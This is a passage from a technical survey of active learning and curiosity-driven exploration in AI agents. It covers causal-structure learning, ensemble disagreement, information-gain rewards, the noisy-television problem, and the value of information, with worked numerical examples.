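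Murphy compared active learning with random interventions and passive observation on three standard networks. The active learner found the structure much faster than the other two on the five- and eight-variable networks. On the twelve-variable network it did no better than random interventions, which Murphy attributes to drawing too few samples. On the eight-variable network, the passive learner was at first slightly better than the other two at predicting observations made without interventions, even though its graph was wrong. It was worse at predicting the results of interventions, especially when several variables were set at once. A learner that scores well on ordinary prediction tests can therefore still mislead a planner.

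The number of possible graphs is a serious obstacle. There are 25 graphs for three variables, 29,281 for five and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. Murphy's program samples plausible graphs by repeatedly adding, removing or reversing one arrow. Tong and Koller's program samples orderings in which causes come before effects, and there are only 3.6 million orderings of ten variables. *Bayesian optimal experimental design for inferring causal structure* (2021) presents a method that chooses interventions from simple summaries of the current posterior, which avoids recomputing the posterior for every hypothetical result.

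Differentiable methods treat the choice of variables and values as continuous, so they can improve a batch of interventions by gradient steps instead of scoring every candidate. Other methods choose interventions to answer a particular causal question. If the agent with three possible graphs needs to know only whether Y affects Z, setting either Y or Z answers the question completely and provides 0.92 bits of information, while setting X provides 0.25 bits.

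Hidden causes are a harder problem, and Murphy's method assumes there are none. Suppose a hidden switch controls both lamps. When the agent sets X, Y is still on half the time, just as it would be if X copied Y. An agent that considers only the two copying hypotheses and only sets X will become almost certain that X copies Y. It could discover the mistake by setting Y and finding that X doesn't respond, but only if it also considers a hidden cause.

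### Agents that experiment on symbolic models

Recent systems apply these ideas to models made of rules or program code. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents OHCAM, which learns when an action has an effect and which objects it affects. In the paper's example, a robot wipes a plate with a sponge. The plate gets cleaner if the sponge is clean and dirtier if it isn't, and a soda can standing on the plate falls off.

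OHCAM begins with the simplest hypotheses about each possible effect: the action never causes it, always causes it, or always reverses it. It adds a condition, such as "the sponge is clean", only when the data suggest the condition could explain them better. Each wrong prediction lowers a hypothesis's probability by a fixed factor rather than to zero, so one bad sensor reading can't rule out the correct hypothesis.

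OHCAM chooses actions using the BALD score. Its hypotheses make definite predictions, so the score is the entropy of their weighted vote. Suppose a robot is about to move a block that may be magnetically attached to another. One hypothesis predicts that only the first block will move, two predict that both will, and one predicts that the action will fail. With equal weights, the vote has an entropy of 1.5 bits. OHCAM avoids greedy choices by simulating sequences of actions under models drawn from its beliefs. It adds up the scores along each sequence, giving less weight to situations it is less likely to reach, and then acts on the best sequence as in model-predictive control.

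After 100 actions in each of six simulated planning domains, OHCAM's models solved at least 96% of test tasks in five domains and 70% in the sixth. The strongest competitor overall, which learned from expert demonstrations, solved at least 96% in two domains. Other learning methods also did better with data OHCAM collected than with random data, which suggests that its choice of actions accounts for part of its success. On a real robot arm, OHCAM learned from 250 actions and solved all 15 test tasks.

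OHCAM's designers give it the vocabulary for describing objects and the list of actions. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) gives its agent the list of actions but not the vocabulary. The agent was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal from the screen. A language model writes a Python program to simulate the game and notes down hypotheses that are still too vague to code. A separate table of beliefs records what happened each time the agent applied an action to a type of object in a given context.

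The games are deterministic, so mixed results in the table mean that the agent has overlooked some condition. OPINE-World looks for a distinction that would separate the results, such as whether a neighbouring tile is red. It then gives each entry a priority for further testing:

priority = 1 − (count of the most common result) / (1 + number of trials)

An untried action has a priority of 1. After nine identical results the priority is 0.1, and after ten trials split evenly between two results it is 0.55. This rule of thumb doesn't calculate information gain, and it depends on the world being deterministic. In the room with the switch, the panel and the light, the light's button would keep a priority of about 0.5 forever.

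With Claude Opus 4.8 as its language model, OPINE-World completed 20 of the 25 public games, or 80%. Its score for efficiency relative to human players was 78.4%, compared with 1.5% for the language model alone. When Courtis and colleagues removed the table of beliefs, it completed 12 games and scored 58.2%. They looked more closely at nine games in which the two versions reached different levels:

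| | With beliefs | Without beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Levels completed | 60 | 27 |
| Distinct effects discovered | 920 | 449 |
| Discovered effects that the model captured | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Repeated action sequences | 6.0% | 14.4% |

Both versions could model nearly everything they saw, but the version without beliefs saw about half as much. Some of this difference may arise because an agent that gets further through the levels meets more effects. A baseline that explored at random gathered little useful evidence and often disrupted plans that were already good. In some games, the table of beliefs led the agent to investigate uncertainties that had nothing to do with the goal. Courtis and colleagues note that an agent often can't tell in advance which uncertainties are irrelevant.

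### Information gain and value in one score

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, use information gain to choose between whole model structures. They work in *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as ways of minimising quantities related to surprise. An agent in this theory prefers plans with low *expected free energy*:

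G = −(expected information gain) − E[log P(outcome | preferences)]

The second term represents the agent's goals as a probability distribution that gives high probability to the outcomes it wants. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) gives the example of a creature whose distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C. It finds being cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. Without the first term, minimising G would be equivalent to maximising expected utility, where the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its preferred probability. Levine explains that an ordinary utility maximiser values information only for the better decisions it leads to, and must plan ahead to work out that value. Adding information gain to the score is a substitute for that planning that takes less computation.

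Earlier versions counted information about the present state of the world and about the model's parameters. Friston and colleagues add information about which of several models is correct. In their test, an agent faces three coloured balls, sees one at a time, and must choose a colour. The correct colour is that of the left ball if the centre ball is red, the centre ball if it is green, and the right ball if it is blue. The agent starts with 81 candidate rules. It keeps counts of which choices were correct in which situations and uses them to quickly compute the probability of each rule. It adopts a rule once the odds in its favour exceed about nine million to one.

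The full agent took 19.4 trials on average to settle on a rule, and it chose a wrong rule in one of 64 games. Without the information gain about models and parameters, it took 28.5 trials. Without any information gain, it failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half the games. In one sequence of trials, an agent that sought information about parameters and states, but not models, eliminated most of the rules but then could not decide between two. Seeking information about models seems to matter most at this late stage, when only an experiment chosen to separate the last few candidates will help.

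The test provides less evidence about how to balance learning against reward. The agent's preferences assign +2 nats to a correct answer, −6 to a wrong one and 0 to no answer. A guess with a one-in-three chance of being right has an expected value of −3.3 nats, while learning whether it was right provides at most 0.69 nats of information. The agent would have little reason to guess, so Friston and colleagues had it start with no preference between outcomes and adopt these preferences only after it had settled on a rule. The agent also started with complete information about the task except for the rule, and the true rule was among its candidates.

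### Why good decisions require a causal model

A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt connects causal knowledge to performance. In Levine's statement of it, an agent makes a decision and receives a known utility that depends on the decision and on variables in its environment. Someone changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable or flipping its value, or hides some of the agent's observations, and the agent knows which change is in force. Its *regret* is how much lower its expected utility is than that of the best policy for the changed environment. If its regret is at most δ under every such change, its behaviour determines an approximate causal model of the variables that affect the utility. The model's error shrinks to zero as δ does, and if the agent has no regret, its behaviour determines the causal graph and its probabilities exactly.

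The proof extracts the model from the points at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose treatment A cures 80% of patients with a certain gene and nobody else, while treatment B cures an unknown fraction p of patients without the gene and nobody with it. As an observer varies the proportion α of patients who have the gene, an optimal agent switches treatments when 0.8α = p(1 − α). If it switches at α = ⅓, p must be 0.4. Repeating this with other changes recovers the rest of the model.

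The theorem holds for almost all environments it covers, with exceptions such as exact ties between options. It also requires that the decision not alter the environmental variables that determine the utility, which excludes most problems where an agent acts over many steps. Levine describes a later result by Richens, Everitt and David Abel for agents that pursue goals that take many steps. If such an agent succeeds across a wide enough range of goals, an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities from its policy.

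Neither result specifies which experiment an agent should run first. Both assume an agent that already performs well and show what its behaviour implies, without describing how it learned or how much data it needed. The interventions in the first theorem are tests that an observer applies to the finished agent. The theorem requires good performance under all of them and doesn't consider their order or the resources they use. It does limit what the agent has to learn, because the model it guarantees includes only variables that affect the utility. In the room with three devices, a good decision-maker must know how the switch is wired but doesn't need to know the panel's pattern.

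## Seeking out uncertainty in learned world models

An agent can calculate its expected information gain (EIG) exactly when it has only two wirings or three causal graphs to compare. But most learned world models are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can list every parameter setting that fits the data. Researchers therefore train several networks and send the agent wherever their predictions differ most. This *ensemble disagreement* serves as an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes itself rather than receiving from a task.

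### The exploration loop

Two systems set the pattern. Pranav Shyam, Wojciech Jaśkowski and Faustino Gomez presented Model-Based Active Exploration (MAX) in 2019, and Ramanan Sekar and colleagues presented Plan2Explore in 2020. Both use an ensemble to look for informative experiences in imagination before the agent acts. Plan2Explore works from camera images, and the members of its ensemble predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The general loop has five steps:

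1. Train several predictors on all the transitions collected so far, starting each from different random parameters.
2. Use the model to imagine where different sequences of actions would lead.
3. Reward each imagined step by how much the predictors disagree about it.
4. Act in the real environment, following either the best sequence or a policy trained on the imagined rewards.
5. Add the new transitions to the data and retrain.

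The networks make similar predictions where the agent has plenty of data, because they have all been fitted to the same transitions. Elsewhere, the data don't constrain their predictions, which differ because the networks started from different weights. As the agent collects data there, the predictions move closer together and the reward shrinks, so the agent moves on.

*Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022) applied the loop to a simulated robot arm with a few blocks. Disagreement is the variance of the networks' predictions, summed over all the numbers that describe the scene. Suppose five networks predict how far two different pushes will slide a block. If they predict 4, 4, 5, 4 and 5 centimetres for the first push, the variance is 0.24. If they predict 1, 9, 4, 12 and 6 centimetres for the second, it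 is 14.64, and the planner will prefer the second push.

The robot had no task. In each round it acted for 2,000 steps and then retrained its models. After eight rounds it was repeatedly moving a block, and after about 30 it was picking blocks up. By round 50 it was often throwing and flipping them. Sancaktar and colleagues then gave the planner rewards for tasks such as stacking and throwing, and it solved these tasks using the same models without further training.

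### Planning ahead for disagreement

An older family of methods rewards surprise only after it happens. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), for example, rewards an agent for the difference between the next state its model predicted and the actual next state. Suppose a robot knocks open a cupboard and a ball rolls out. The reward trains the robot to open that cupboard again, but a second visit earns less because the model has already learned about the ball. The robot also has no reason to try the closed cupboard beside it, where it has never earned a reward.

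Exact information gain has the same drawback if the agent calculates it from completed transitions. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) point out in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this calculation requires observing the next state and updating the posterior each time. Expected information gain averages over predicted next states instead, so an agent can compute it before acting, as it can with disagreement. With either measure, the agent can find a promising state it has never visited and plan the steps to reach it.

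Sancaktar and colleagues provide some evidence that looking ahead matters. They used disagreement between ordinary neural networks both as the target of a planner that looked ahead and as a reward for training a policy on steps already taken. With the robot arm, the planner eventually flipped and lifted blocks, while the policy rarely touched them even after 300 rounds, or 600,000 steps. The difference may not be due entirely to foresight, because the policy also had to learn from its rewards, and a slow learning algorithm would produce a similar gap.

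### When disagreement measures information

If the hypotheses are the members of an ensemble, the outcome form of the EIG becomes

EIG ≈ H[average of the members' predictions] − average of H[each member's prediction]

Caron and colleagues show that the right-hand side is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a standard measure of how much several probability distributions differ. It equals the information that an observation would provide about which member is correct. It also approximates the information the observation would provide about the environment itself if the members resemble a fair sample from the posterior, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

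Plan2Explore and the block-moving robot use the variance of the predictions, which is simpler. If the outcome has Gaussian noise of variance σ² and the predictions are spread in a roughly Gaussian way with variance v, the earlier formula for Gaussian models becomes

EIG ≈ ½ log₂(1 + v/σ²)

The action with the largest v also has the largest EIG when the noise is equally strong everywhere, but it may not when the noise varies. Suppose v is 4 and σ² is 16 in a noisy corner of a room, while v is 1 and σ² is 0.25 in a quiet corner. The EIG is about 1.16 bits per visit in the quiet corner and 0.16 in the noisy one, but an agent that chooses the largest v goes to the noisy corner.

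The size of the ensemble also limits how much information gain it can measure. Finding out which of five networks is correct provides at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, however much there is to learn about the world.

### Counting a discovery only once

Plan2Explore scores each imagined step separately. If the networks disagree about one junction in a maze, a plan that passes through the junction ten times collects the reward ten times, although the first visit or two would resolve most of the disagreement. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) correct this in *CIG* with a reward called Conditional Information Gain. They start with the information a whole trajectory would provide about the model. As with any series of experiments, this is the sum of the gains from each step, provided each gain takes the earlier steps into account.

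Nobody can compute these gains exactly for a deep network, so CIG estimates them from the ensemble. At each step, every member's prediction differs from the ensemble's average in some direction and by some amount. If the same members deviate in the same way at two steps, observing one outcome will largely settle the other. CIG compares the deviations at steps j and t with the quantity

K(j, t) = average over members of (deviation at j) · (deviation at t)

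where the dot is the ordinary product of two vectors. K(t, t) is the disagreement at step t, the same signal that Plan2Explore uses. The reward is

r(t) = log [ K(t, t) + noise − redundancy ]

The noise term is the estimated noise variance summed over all dimensions. The redundancy is the part of the disagreement at step t that earlier steps already account for.

Suppose the disagreement is 4 at every step and the noise term is 1. The reward for the first step is log 5 ≈ 1.61. If the second step measures the same unknown quantity, the redundancy is 4²/5 = 3.2, and the reward falls to log 1.8 ≈ 0.59. A third measurement of that quantity earns 0.37. A step that measures an unrelated quantity has no redundancy and earns the full 1.61. Plan2Explore would give each of these steps a reward of 4.

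The method simplifies the problem by treating the noise as equally strong everywhere and replacing the mixture of the members' predictions with a single Gaussian. A direct calculation from that Gaussian is limited by the ensemble's size. Five predictions can differ from their average in only four independent directions, so one observation of a complicated state can use up the measurable information and leave nothing to reward later. Reducing each comparison between steps to the single number K avoids this, but it discards the directions of the disagreement, and the total is no longer a bound on the information gain. The rewards along a trajectory add up to the logarithm of a determinant, so the result has the same form as D-optimality.

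Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other methods on twelve simulated tasks, with five runs for each. All seven methods explored without task rewards and used the same world model, DreamerV2, which generated imagined trajectories of about 15 steps. In a maze made of many rooms, CIG reached the goal about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. Its advantage over Plan2Explore was also large when a four-legged robot explored a maze and when an arm rearranged three cubes, two tasks in which consecutive steps often expose the same gap in the model. Removing the correction for redundancy slowed learning in the four-legged robot's maze.

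Across all twelve tasks, CIG had at least a 79% estimated chance of beating any given rival on a randomly chosen task. But in an obstructed maze, a method that rewards variety in the states visited succeeded about twice as often as CIG, and in a small scene with few possible arrangements, Plan2Explore covered everything sooner. The experiments measured how much the agents reached and achieved while exploring, but not whether CIG's data produce a better model for planning later tasks.

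### The noisy television

A television showing random static is the classic trap for curious agents. The next frame is unpredictable, so an agent that seeks surprise may never stop watching. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes static that is always present from static that the agent can switch on, for example with a remote control. The paper models the agent's next observation as a predictable part, which depends on the state and action, plus noise that is independent of both.

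Prediction error falls into the trap because the average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = (error in the predicted average)² + variance of the noise

Training can remove only the error in the predicted average. In the room with the switch, the panel and the light, the best prediction for the light is 0.5, halfway between off (0) and on (1), which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every press. The panel and the switch become perfectly predictable after one try each, so an agent that seeks prediction error will press the light's button forever.

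An agent with correct beliefs about its own ignorance avoids this. In the original example, the agent already knows the light's odds, so the EIG is zero from the start. If it instead has to learn the odds, and initially considers every probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, the first press has an EIG of 0.28 bits. After a hundred presses that split evenly between on and off, the next press has an EIG of about 0.007 bits, and the agent would learn more from almost anything else in the room.

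Caron and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the agent's prior allows for the true dynamics and some technical conditions hold, the information gain from a transition tends to zero as data accumulate, but prediction error need not. The difference also matters when an agent adds an intrinsic reward to a task's rewards. Once that bonus fades, the agent is left with its original task, whereas a permanent bonus can keep encouraging the wrong behaviour.

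The bonus can fade slowly. For one family of smooth functions, Caron and colleagues derive a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of samples, d the number of dimensions and α the smoothness of the function. With α = 2, halving the bonus takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions and 4,096 times as much in 20. These figures assume that the agent does not choose its samples, and active sampling may do better.

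Joseph and colleagues added a source of random observations that the agent's actions could trigger. On all three noisy gridworld tasks, five of the seven methods, including ICM, dropped to almost no successes. Only CIG and Plan2Explore, the two that rely entirely on ensemble disagreement, still succeeded regularly. These results favor disagreement. Joseph and colleagues go further and describe both methods as immune to this kind of noise by construction, but Plan2Explore covered less of the four-legged robot's maze once they added noise.

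### Why real estimates still fail

Disagreement about noise disappears only after the networks have seen enough of it. Suppose each network estimates the average brightness of every pixel on a noisy screen from its own 100 samples. If the noise in each pixel has a variance of 1, the networks' estimates still differ with a variance of about 0.01 per pixel. On a screen with 10,000 pixels, the total disagreement is about 100. If the networks' estimates of a door's position differ with a variance of 1, the screen produces a hundred times more disagreement than the door, and the agent is drawn to the screen. More samples would correct this, but the agent has to keep watching the screen to get them. Disagreement about stronger noise takes longer to shrink, so unequal noise distorts exploration even when every network is learning correctly.

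A small ensemble can fail in the opposite way. Suppose five networks predict whether the switch in the room has direct or reversed wiring, and each is equally likely to settle on either. In one case out of 16, all five will agree by chance. Their disagreement is then zero, so the agent ignores the switch even though it hasn't learned the wiring.

Uncertainty estimates can also mislead the agent when the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true dynamics. If the light actually follows a schedule that the networks don't have the inputs to represent, they will all learn to predict 0.5, and the agent will treat a predictable device as noise because the networks agree. The design of the model also affects where uncertainty appears. Sancaktar and colleagues compared networks that represent each object separately with ordinary networks that take in the whole scene. In a simulated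 playground, the object-based networks' disagreement was concentrated around the objects after 25 rounds. The ordinary networks needed more than 100 rounds to produce useful estimates and also disagreed strongly about the walls. The agent using the ordinary networks needed about ten times as much experience to reach similar rates of interaction with the objects.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* warns that estimates of reducible uncertainty can be poor, and this holds even when the Bayesian calculation is exact and uses the correct model. The BALD score relies on data simulated by the model, and those simulations can be poor when there is little real data.

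For example, an agent considers every bias of a coin equally likely, tosses it once and gets heads. It now gives heads a probability of ⅔, which has an entropy of 0.92 bits. Its BALD score for the next toss is 0.20 bits. Endless tosses would remove all 0.92 bits if the coin always lands heads, but would raise the entropy to 1 bit if the coin is fair. The score correctly averages the reduction in entropy over the agent's beliefs about the coin, but it may be far off for the actual coin.

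This problem matters less in practice than it might seem. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that in simple models BALD tracks the information gained from the next observation better than it tracks the eventual reduction in predictive uncertainty. Yet BALD chose better training data than predictive entropy did, even in experiments where predictive entropy was the better estimate of the eventual reduction. They attribute this to active learning depending mainly on the near future. The results support using BALD to choose the next experiment, but a high score does not guarantee that the model will eventually predict well.

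### Rewarding progress

Hou and colleagues avoid estimating uncertainty at all. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), rewards the agent when its model improves:

reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

If retraining cuts the squared error on a kind of transition from 0.16 to 0.04, the reward is log(0.16/0.04) ≈ 1.39. For static, retraining barely changes the error, so the reward averages about zero. A second network learns to predict the previous model's error. Its prediction is an average, so it is steadier than a single comparison between two models, which could come out negative even when the agent has learned something.

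Hou and colleagues prove that, under an idealised model with Gaussian noise, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that the two are zero in exactly the same cases. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem is weaker than that phrase suggests, because the lower bound still allows a less informative transition to earn a larger reward.

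They tested the method in MountainCar, a control problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In the noisy version, an extra action freezes the car and replaces its observation with random numbers. The table shows what share of 100 regions each method visited, averaged over five runs. Random network distillation (RND) rewards unfamiliar observations, and the inverse-dynamics method rewards prediction error in features the agent can control.

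| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise cut the ensemble's coverage by a third, which confirms that noise affects disagreement in practice. The ensemble still lost far less coverage than the inverse-dynamics method. Learning progress lost the least coverage, but it explored less than the ensemble when there was no noise. Its lead with noise is also uncertain, because the standard deviation between its runs was about 15 percentage points.

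In a three-dimensional maze, agents rewarded for learning progress visited the most places on average, 1,348 of 2,176 across three conditions. Agents rewarded for distance from earlier observations did slightly better without noise, but those rewarded for learning progress did better when one wall showed random pixels and when standing still replaced the view with a random photograph.

Learning progress lacks the main advantage of MAX and Plan2Explore, which can score places the agent has only imagined. With learning progress, the agent has to observe an outcome before it can compute the reward. The method therefore suits an agent that can return many times to a promising area better than one that gets a single chance to choose an experiment.

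### Judging errors where data are scarce

Disagreement and learning progress both rely on the model to assess its own weaknesses. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that this self-assessment is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where it matters most. The model has little basis there for predicting either the outcome or its own error. It has good information about its errors in familiar situations, but more data from those would be largely redundant. An agent choosing between two untried actions needs to know which prediction is worse, and the training data may contain almost nothing about either action.

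Their system, World Action Verifier (WAV), brings in evidence from outside the model's own experience. Videos without action labels are far more plentiful than recordings of robots with labelled actions, and they show which changes in a scene are plausible. WAV trains a generator on such videos and then uses it in a cycle:

1. The generator proposes several plausible future states.
2. An *inverse model* infers which action would lead from the current state to each one.
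3. The world model predicts the result of each inferred action.
4. The agent takes the action for which this prediction is furthest from the proposed state.

Suppose the generator generates a future state in which a drawer is open, and the inverse model infers that pulling the handle would open it. If the world model predicts that the drawer will stay shut after the pull, one of the three components is probably wrong, so pulling the handle will provide useful data.

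The method depends on the inverse model being more accurate than the world model. Liu and colleagues argue that inferring an action is often easier because the relevant evidence may be confined to the gripper and one object, while the world model must predict the whole scene. They prove this for a simple linear model in which a few features reveal the action. The inverse model's advantage grows with the size of the scene and the amount of unrelated noise, and is especially large when labelled data are scarce. In gridworld tests, adding objects or floor tiles that changed colour at random sharply reduced the world model's accuracy but barely affected the inverse model's.

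Liu and colleagues then compared ways of selecting data for a gridworld model that began with 200 labelled transitions. Each method added 100 per round. Choosing by uncertainty improved the model slowly at first, and choosing by learning progress favoured transitions that the model already handled well. WAV came close to an ideal method that selected data using the model's true errors. It also beat selection by uncertainty and by learning progress on six simulated robot tasks. Liu and colleagues report that WAV learned from about half as much data as existing methods, and that policies refined with its world models performed about 22% better in unfamiliar settings with new objects.

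In these experiments, the methods chose from recorded transitions or trajectories, so the agent did not have to reach an informative state on its own. The generator can also mislead WAV by proposing something this robot physically cannot do. Even if the world model correctly predicts that no action will achieve it, the mismatch will be large and the agent will waste an attempt.

### Tests on large pretrained models

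Some of the strongest evidence that seeking uncertainty is worthwhile comes from large models. *RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested the idea on a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into actions. The researchers used ten simulated manipulation tasks and collected extra demonstrations for five that the policy performed poorly on. A separate predictor monitored the policy's uncertainty as it worked. When it first indicated that the policy needed help, the researchers reset the simulator to that state and recorded an expert finishing the task.

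After training on these demonstrations together with the original data, the policy succeeded in 72.4% of 500 trials, up from 59.8% for the original policy. Training on the same number of demonstrations that began at the start of the tasks raised success to only 60.2%. Collecting a demonstration from every uncertain state instead of only the first resulted in 68.4%, though the difference from 72.4% could be due to chance.

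Data from difficult moments can be a valuable addition to a training set but work poorly alone. When trained only on the new demonstrations at the usual learning rate, the policy succeeded at best in 28.4% of trials overall, and in 0.4% on the five tasks that the demonstrations covered. A much lower learning rate, which changes the network less at each training step, raised these figures to 62.8% and 34.4%. Training on the old and new data together raised them further, to 72.4% and 49.2%.

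This experiment supports using uncertainty to decide where to collect data, but it trained a policy, not a world model. An expert chose the actions in the new demonstrations. The predictor had also learned from labelled examples of robots needing help, so it may have detected likely failures as much as gaps in knowledge.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Hansen and Wang assembled 427 hours of video covering 210 simulated control tasks and trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of them. They argue that the model fails mainly where it had too little training data. Sometimes it redraws an unfamiliar maze with walls from a familiar one. At other times it ignores the action or predicts something impossible, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

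They developed three measures to predict such failures without training an ensemble:

- *Reconstruction residual* turns a predicted latent state into an image and back again, then measures how much it has changed.
- *Flow instability* measures how much the prediction shifts during the repeated refinements by which the model generates it.
- *Variation between seeds* compares several predictions for the same action, each generated from different random noise.

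All three measures are larger in busy scenes, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the usual amount of motion. The adjusted measures correlated strongly with the model's actual errors, at about 0.8 in absolute value. They were also better than motion alone at identifying tasks on which the model ignored actions. Hansen and Wang also tested for predictions that drift away from reality, and motion alone was slightly better than the reconstruction residual at identifying this failure. None of the three measures estimates information gain. For instance, variation between seeds would remain high for a coin flip that the model had learned perfectly, so an agent that sought it could get stuck watching a television that shows random noise.

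In the main experiment, the reconstruction residual alone was the curiosity reward. The agent imagined candidate trajectories of 32 steps, picked the one with the largest residual, carried out 16 steps and planned again. It collected 50 trajectories on each of 20 tasks, ten new to the model and ten familiar. Hansen and Wang then fine-tuned the model on these data and used it to plan. They did the same with 50 trajectories per task from other sources.

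The table gives results for the unfamiliar tasks. Prediction quality is the improvement in image accuracy, in decibels, over repeating the last frame. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Prediction quality | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| No movement | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.00 | 0.325 |
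| Expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | +4.02 | 0.390 |

Curiosity clearly beat random actions and scored about 90% as high as expert or human data, without using either. Its gain over the model without fine-tuning was 57% of the gain from expert or human data. Each score averages only three attempts per task, so small differences may be due to chance. The comparison also omits other exploration methods, such as ensemble disagreement, so it doesn't show whether this reward is better than the alternatives.

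The evidence for curiosity is weaker on the ten familiar tasks. Curiosity raised the planning score from 0.256 to 0.332, but data from a robot that never moved raised it to 0.316. Human play gave the highest score, 0.384.

On the unfamiliar tasks, too, better predictions did not always produce better plans. Fine-tuning on random actions improved prediction quality by about 15 decibels but lowered the planning score from 0.276 to 0.228. Curiosity data led to slightly better predictions but worse plans than expert data. Hansen and Wang suggest that planning depends mainly on accuracy in the narrow range of situations that matter for the task's goal, which an agent exploring for its own sake may seldom visit.

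## Why the largest information gain need not improve decisions

In Hansen and Wang's experiments, random data made a model's predictions better and its plans worse. That can happen when much of what an agent learns has no bearing on its decisions. The case against choosing actions purely by expected information gain (EIG) rests on four premises:

1. Some unknowns affect which decision is best, while others hardly affect it.
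2. The EIG about all of a model's parameters counts bits, whichever unknown they concern.
3. The agent can't collect enough data to learn everything.
4. The agent or its designer knows something about the decisions to come.

If all four hold, an agent that maximises expected information gain may use scarce data to learn things that don't matter for its coming decisions. An agent that takes those decisions into account could do better with the same amount of data.

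The room with the switch, the panel and the light satisfies all four premises if the agent has time to try only one device. The expected information gain is 3 bits for the panel and 1 bit for the switch, so an agent that maximises EIG presses the panel. It learns the pattern but nothing about the wiring, so it picks the right switch position half the time. Trying the switch instead would have let it pick the right position every time.

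The third premise matters because an agent with time for two actions would press the panel, try the switch and lose nothing. But if the room had a hundred such panels, the first press of each would yield 3 bits, so the agent would press all hundred before trying the switch. The delay grows with the number of irrelevant things to learn.

The first premise is weak for some models. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* notes that parameters and predictions are tightly linked in linear models, so learning about the parameters usually improves predictions everywhere. The link can be much looser in deep neural networks, which may have many redundant parameters. Maximising EIG is therefore safer for a simple physical model with a few masses and lengths than for a large learned world model.

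### The value of information

The *value of information* is the expected improvement in the outcome of a later decision that comes from having the data first. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Howard. Let U(a, θ) be the payoff of decision a when the unknown is θ. The value of an experiment x with outcome y is

V(x) = E_y [ max_a E[U(a, θ) | y] ] − max_a E[U(a, θ)]

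The first term is what the agent expects to earn if it sees the outcome before deciding. The second is what it expects to earn if it decides now. In the room, the agent earns 0.5 on average by deciding now.

| Action | EIG | Expected earnings afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the panel | 3 bits | 0.5 | 0 |
| Try the switch | 1 bit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Try the switch, 90% reliable reading | 0.531 bits | 0.9 | 0.4 |
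| Press the light's button | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0 |

Measuring only information about the wiring fixes this example, because the panel would then score 0. But even information about the relevant unknown can fail to improve decisions.

Suppose the agent is already 95% sure that the wiring is direct, and a test reads the wiring correctly 90% of the time. Then

P(test reads "reversed") = 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14

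EIG = H(0.14) − H(0.9) = 0.584 − 0.469 = 0.115 bits

If the test reads "direct", the agent becomes 99.4% sure that the wiring is direct. If it reads "reversed", the agent is still 68% sure of this. Either way it makes the choice it would have made without the test, so its expected reward stays at 0.95. The test has a value of 0 even though it provides 0.115 bits about the wiring, which is the unknown the choice depends on.

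Two such tests together do have value, because two "reversed" readings are enough to change the agent's choice:

| Readings | Probability | Belief in direct wiring | Best choice | Contribution to earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "direct" | 0.770 | 99.9% | Direct | 0.7695 |
| One of each | 0.180 | 95% | Direct | 0.1710 |
| Both "reversed" | 0.050 | 19% | Reversed | 0.0405 |

The contributions add up to 0.981, so the two tests have a value of 0.031. The agent can stop after the first test if the result is "direct", because a second test can't change its choice. With this rule, it uses 1.14 tests on average and still gains the full 0.031.

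This is a problem for replacing EIG with the value of information in a greedy rule. A greedy agent that maximises the value of information would assign no value to the first test, and would never start if testing carried even a tiny penalty. One that maximises EIG would take the first test and, after a "reversed" reading, probably the second, because in this case information gain rewards steps towards a useful result even when those steps have no value on their own.

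The first step towards an informative observation may itself yield no information, as with the key to the locked panel. In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026), the first action has an expected information gain (EIG) of exactly zero in every test environment. Choosing one action at a time by EIG succeeded in two of the four environments, while searching over whole sequences succeeded in all four. Planning several steps ahead helps whether the agent is maximising information or value.

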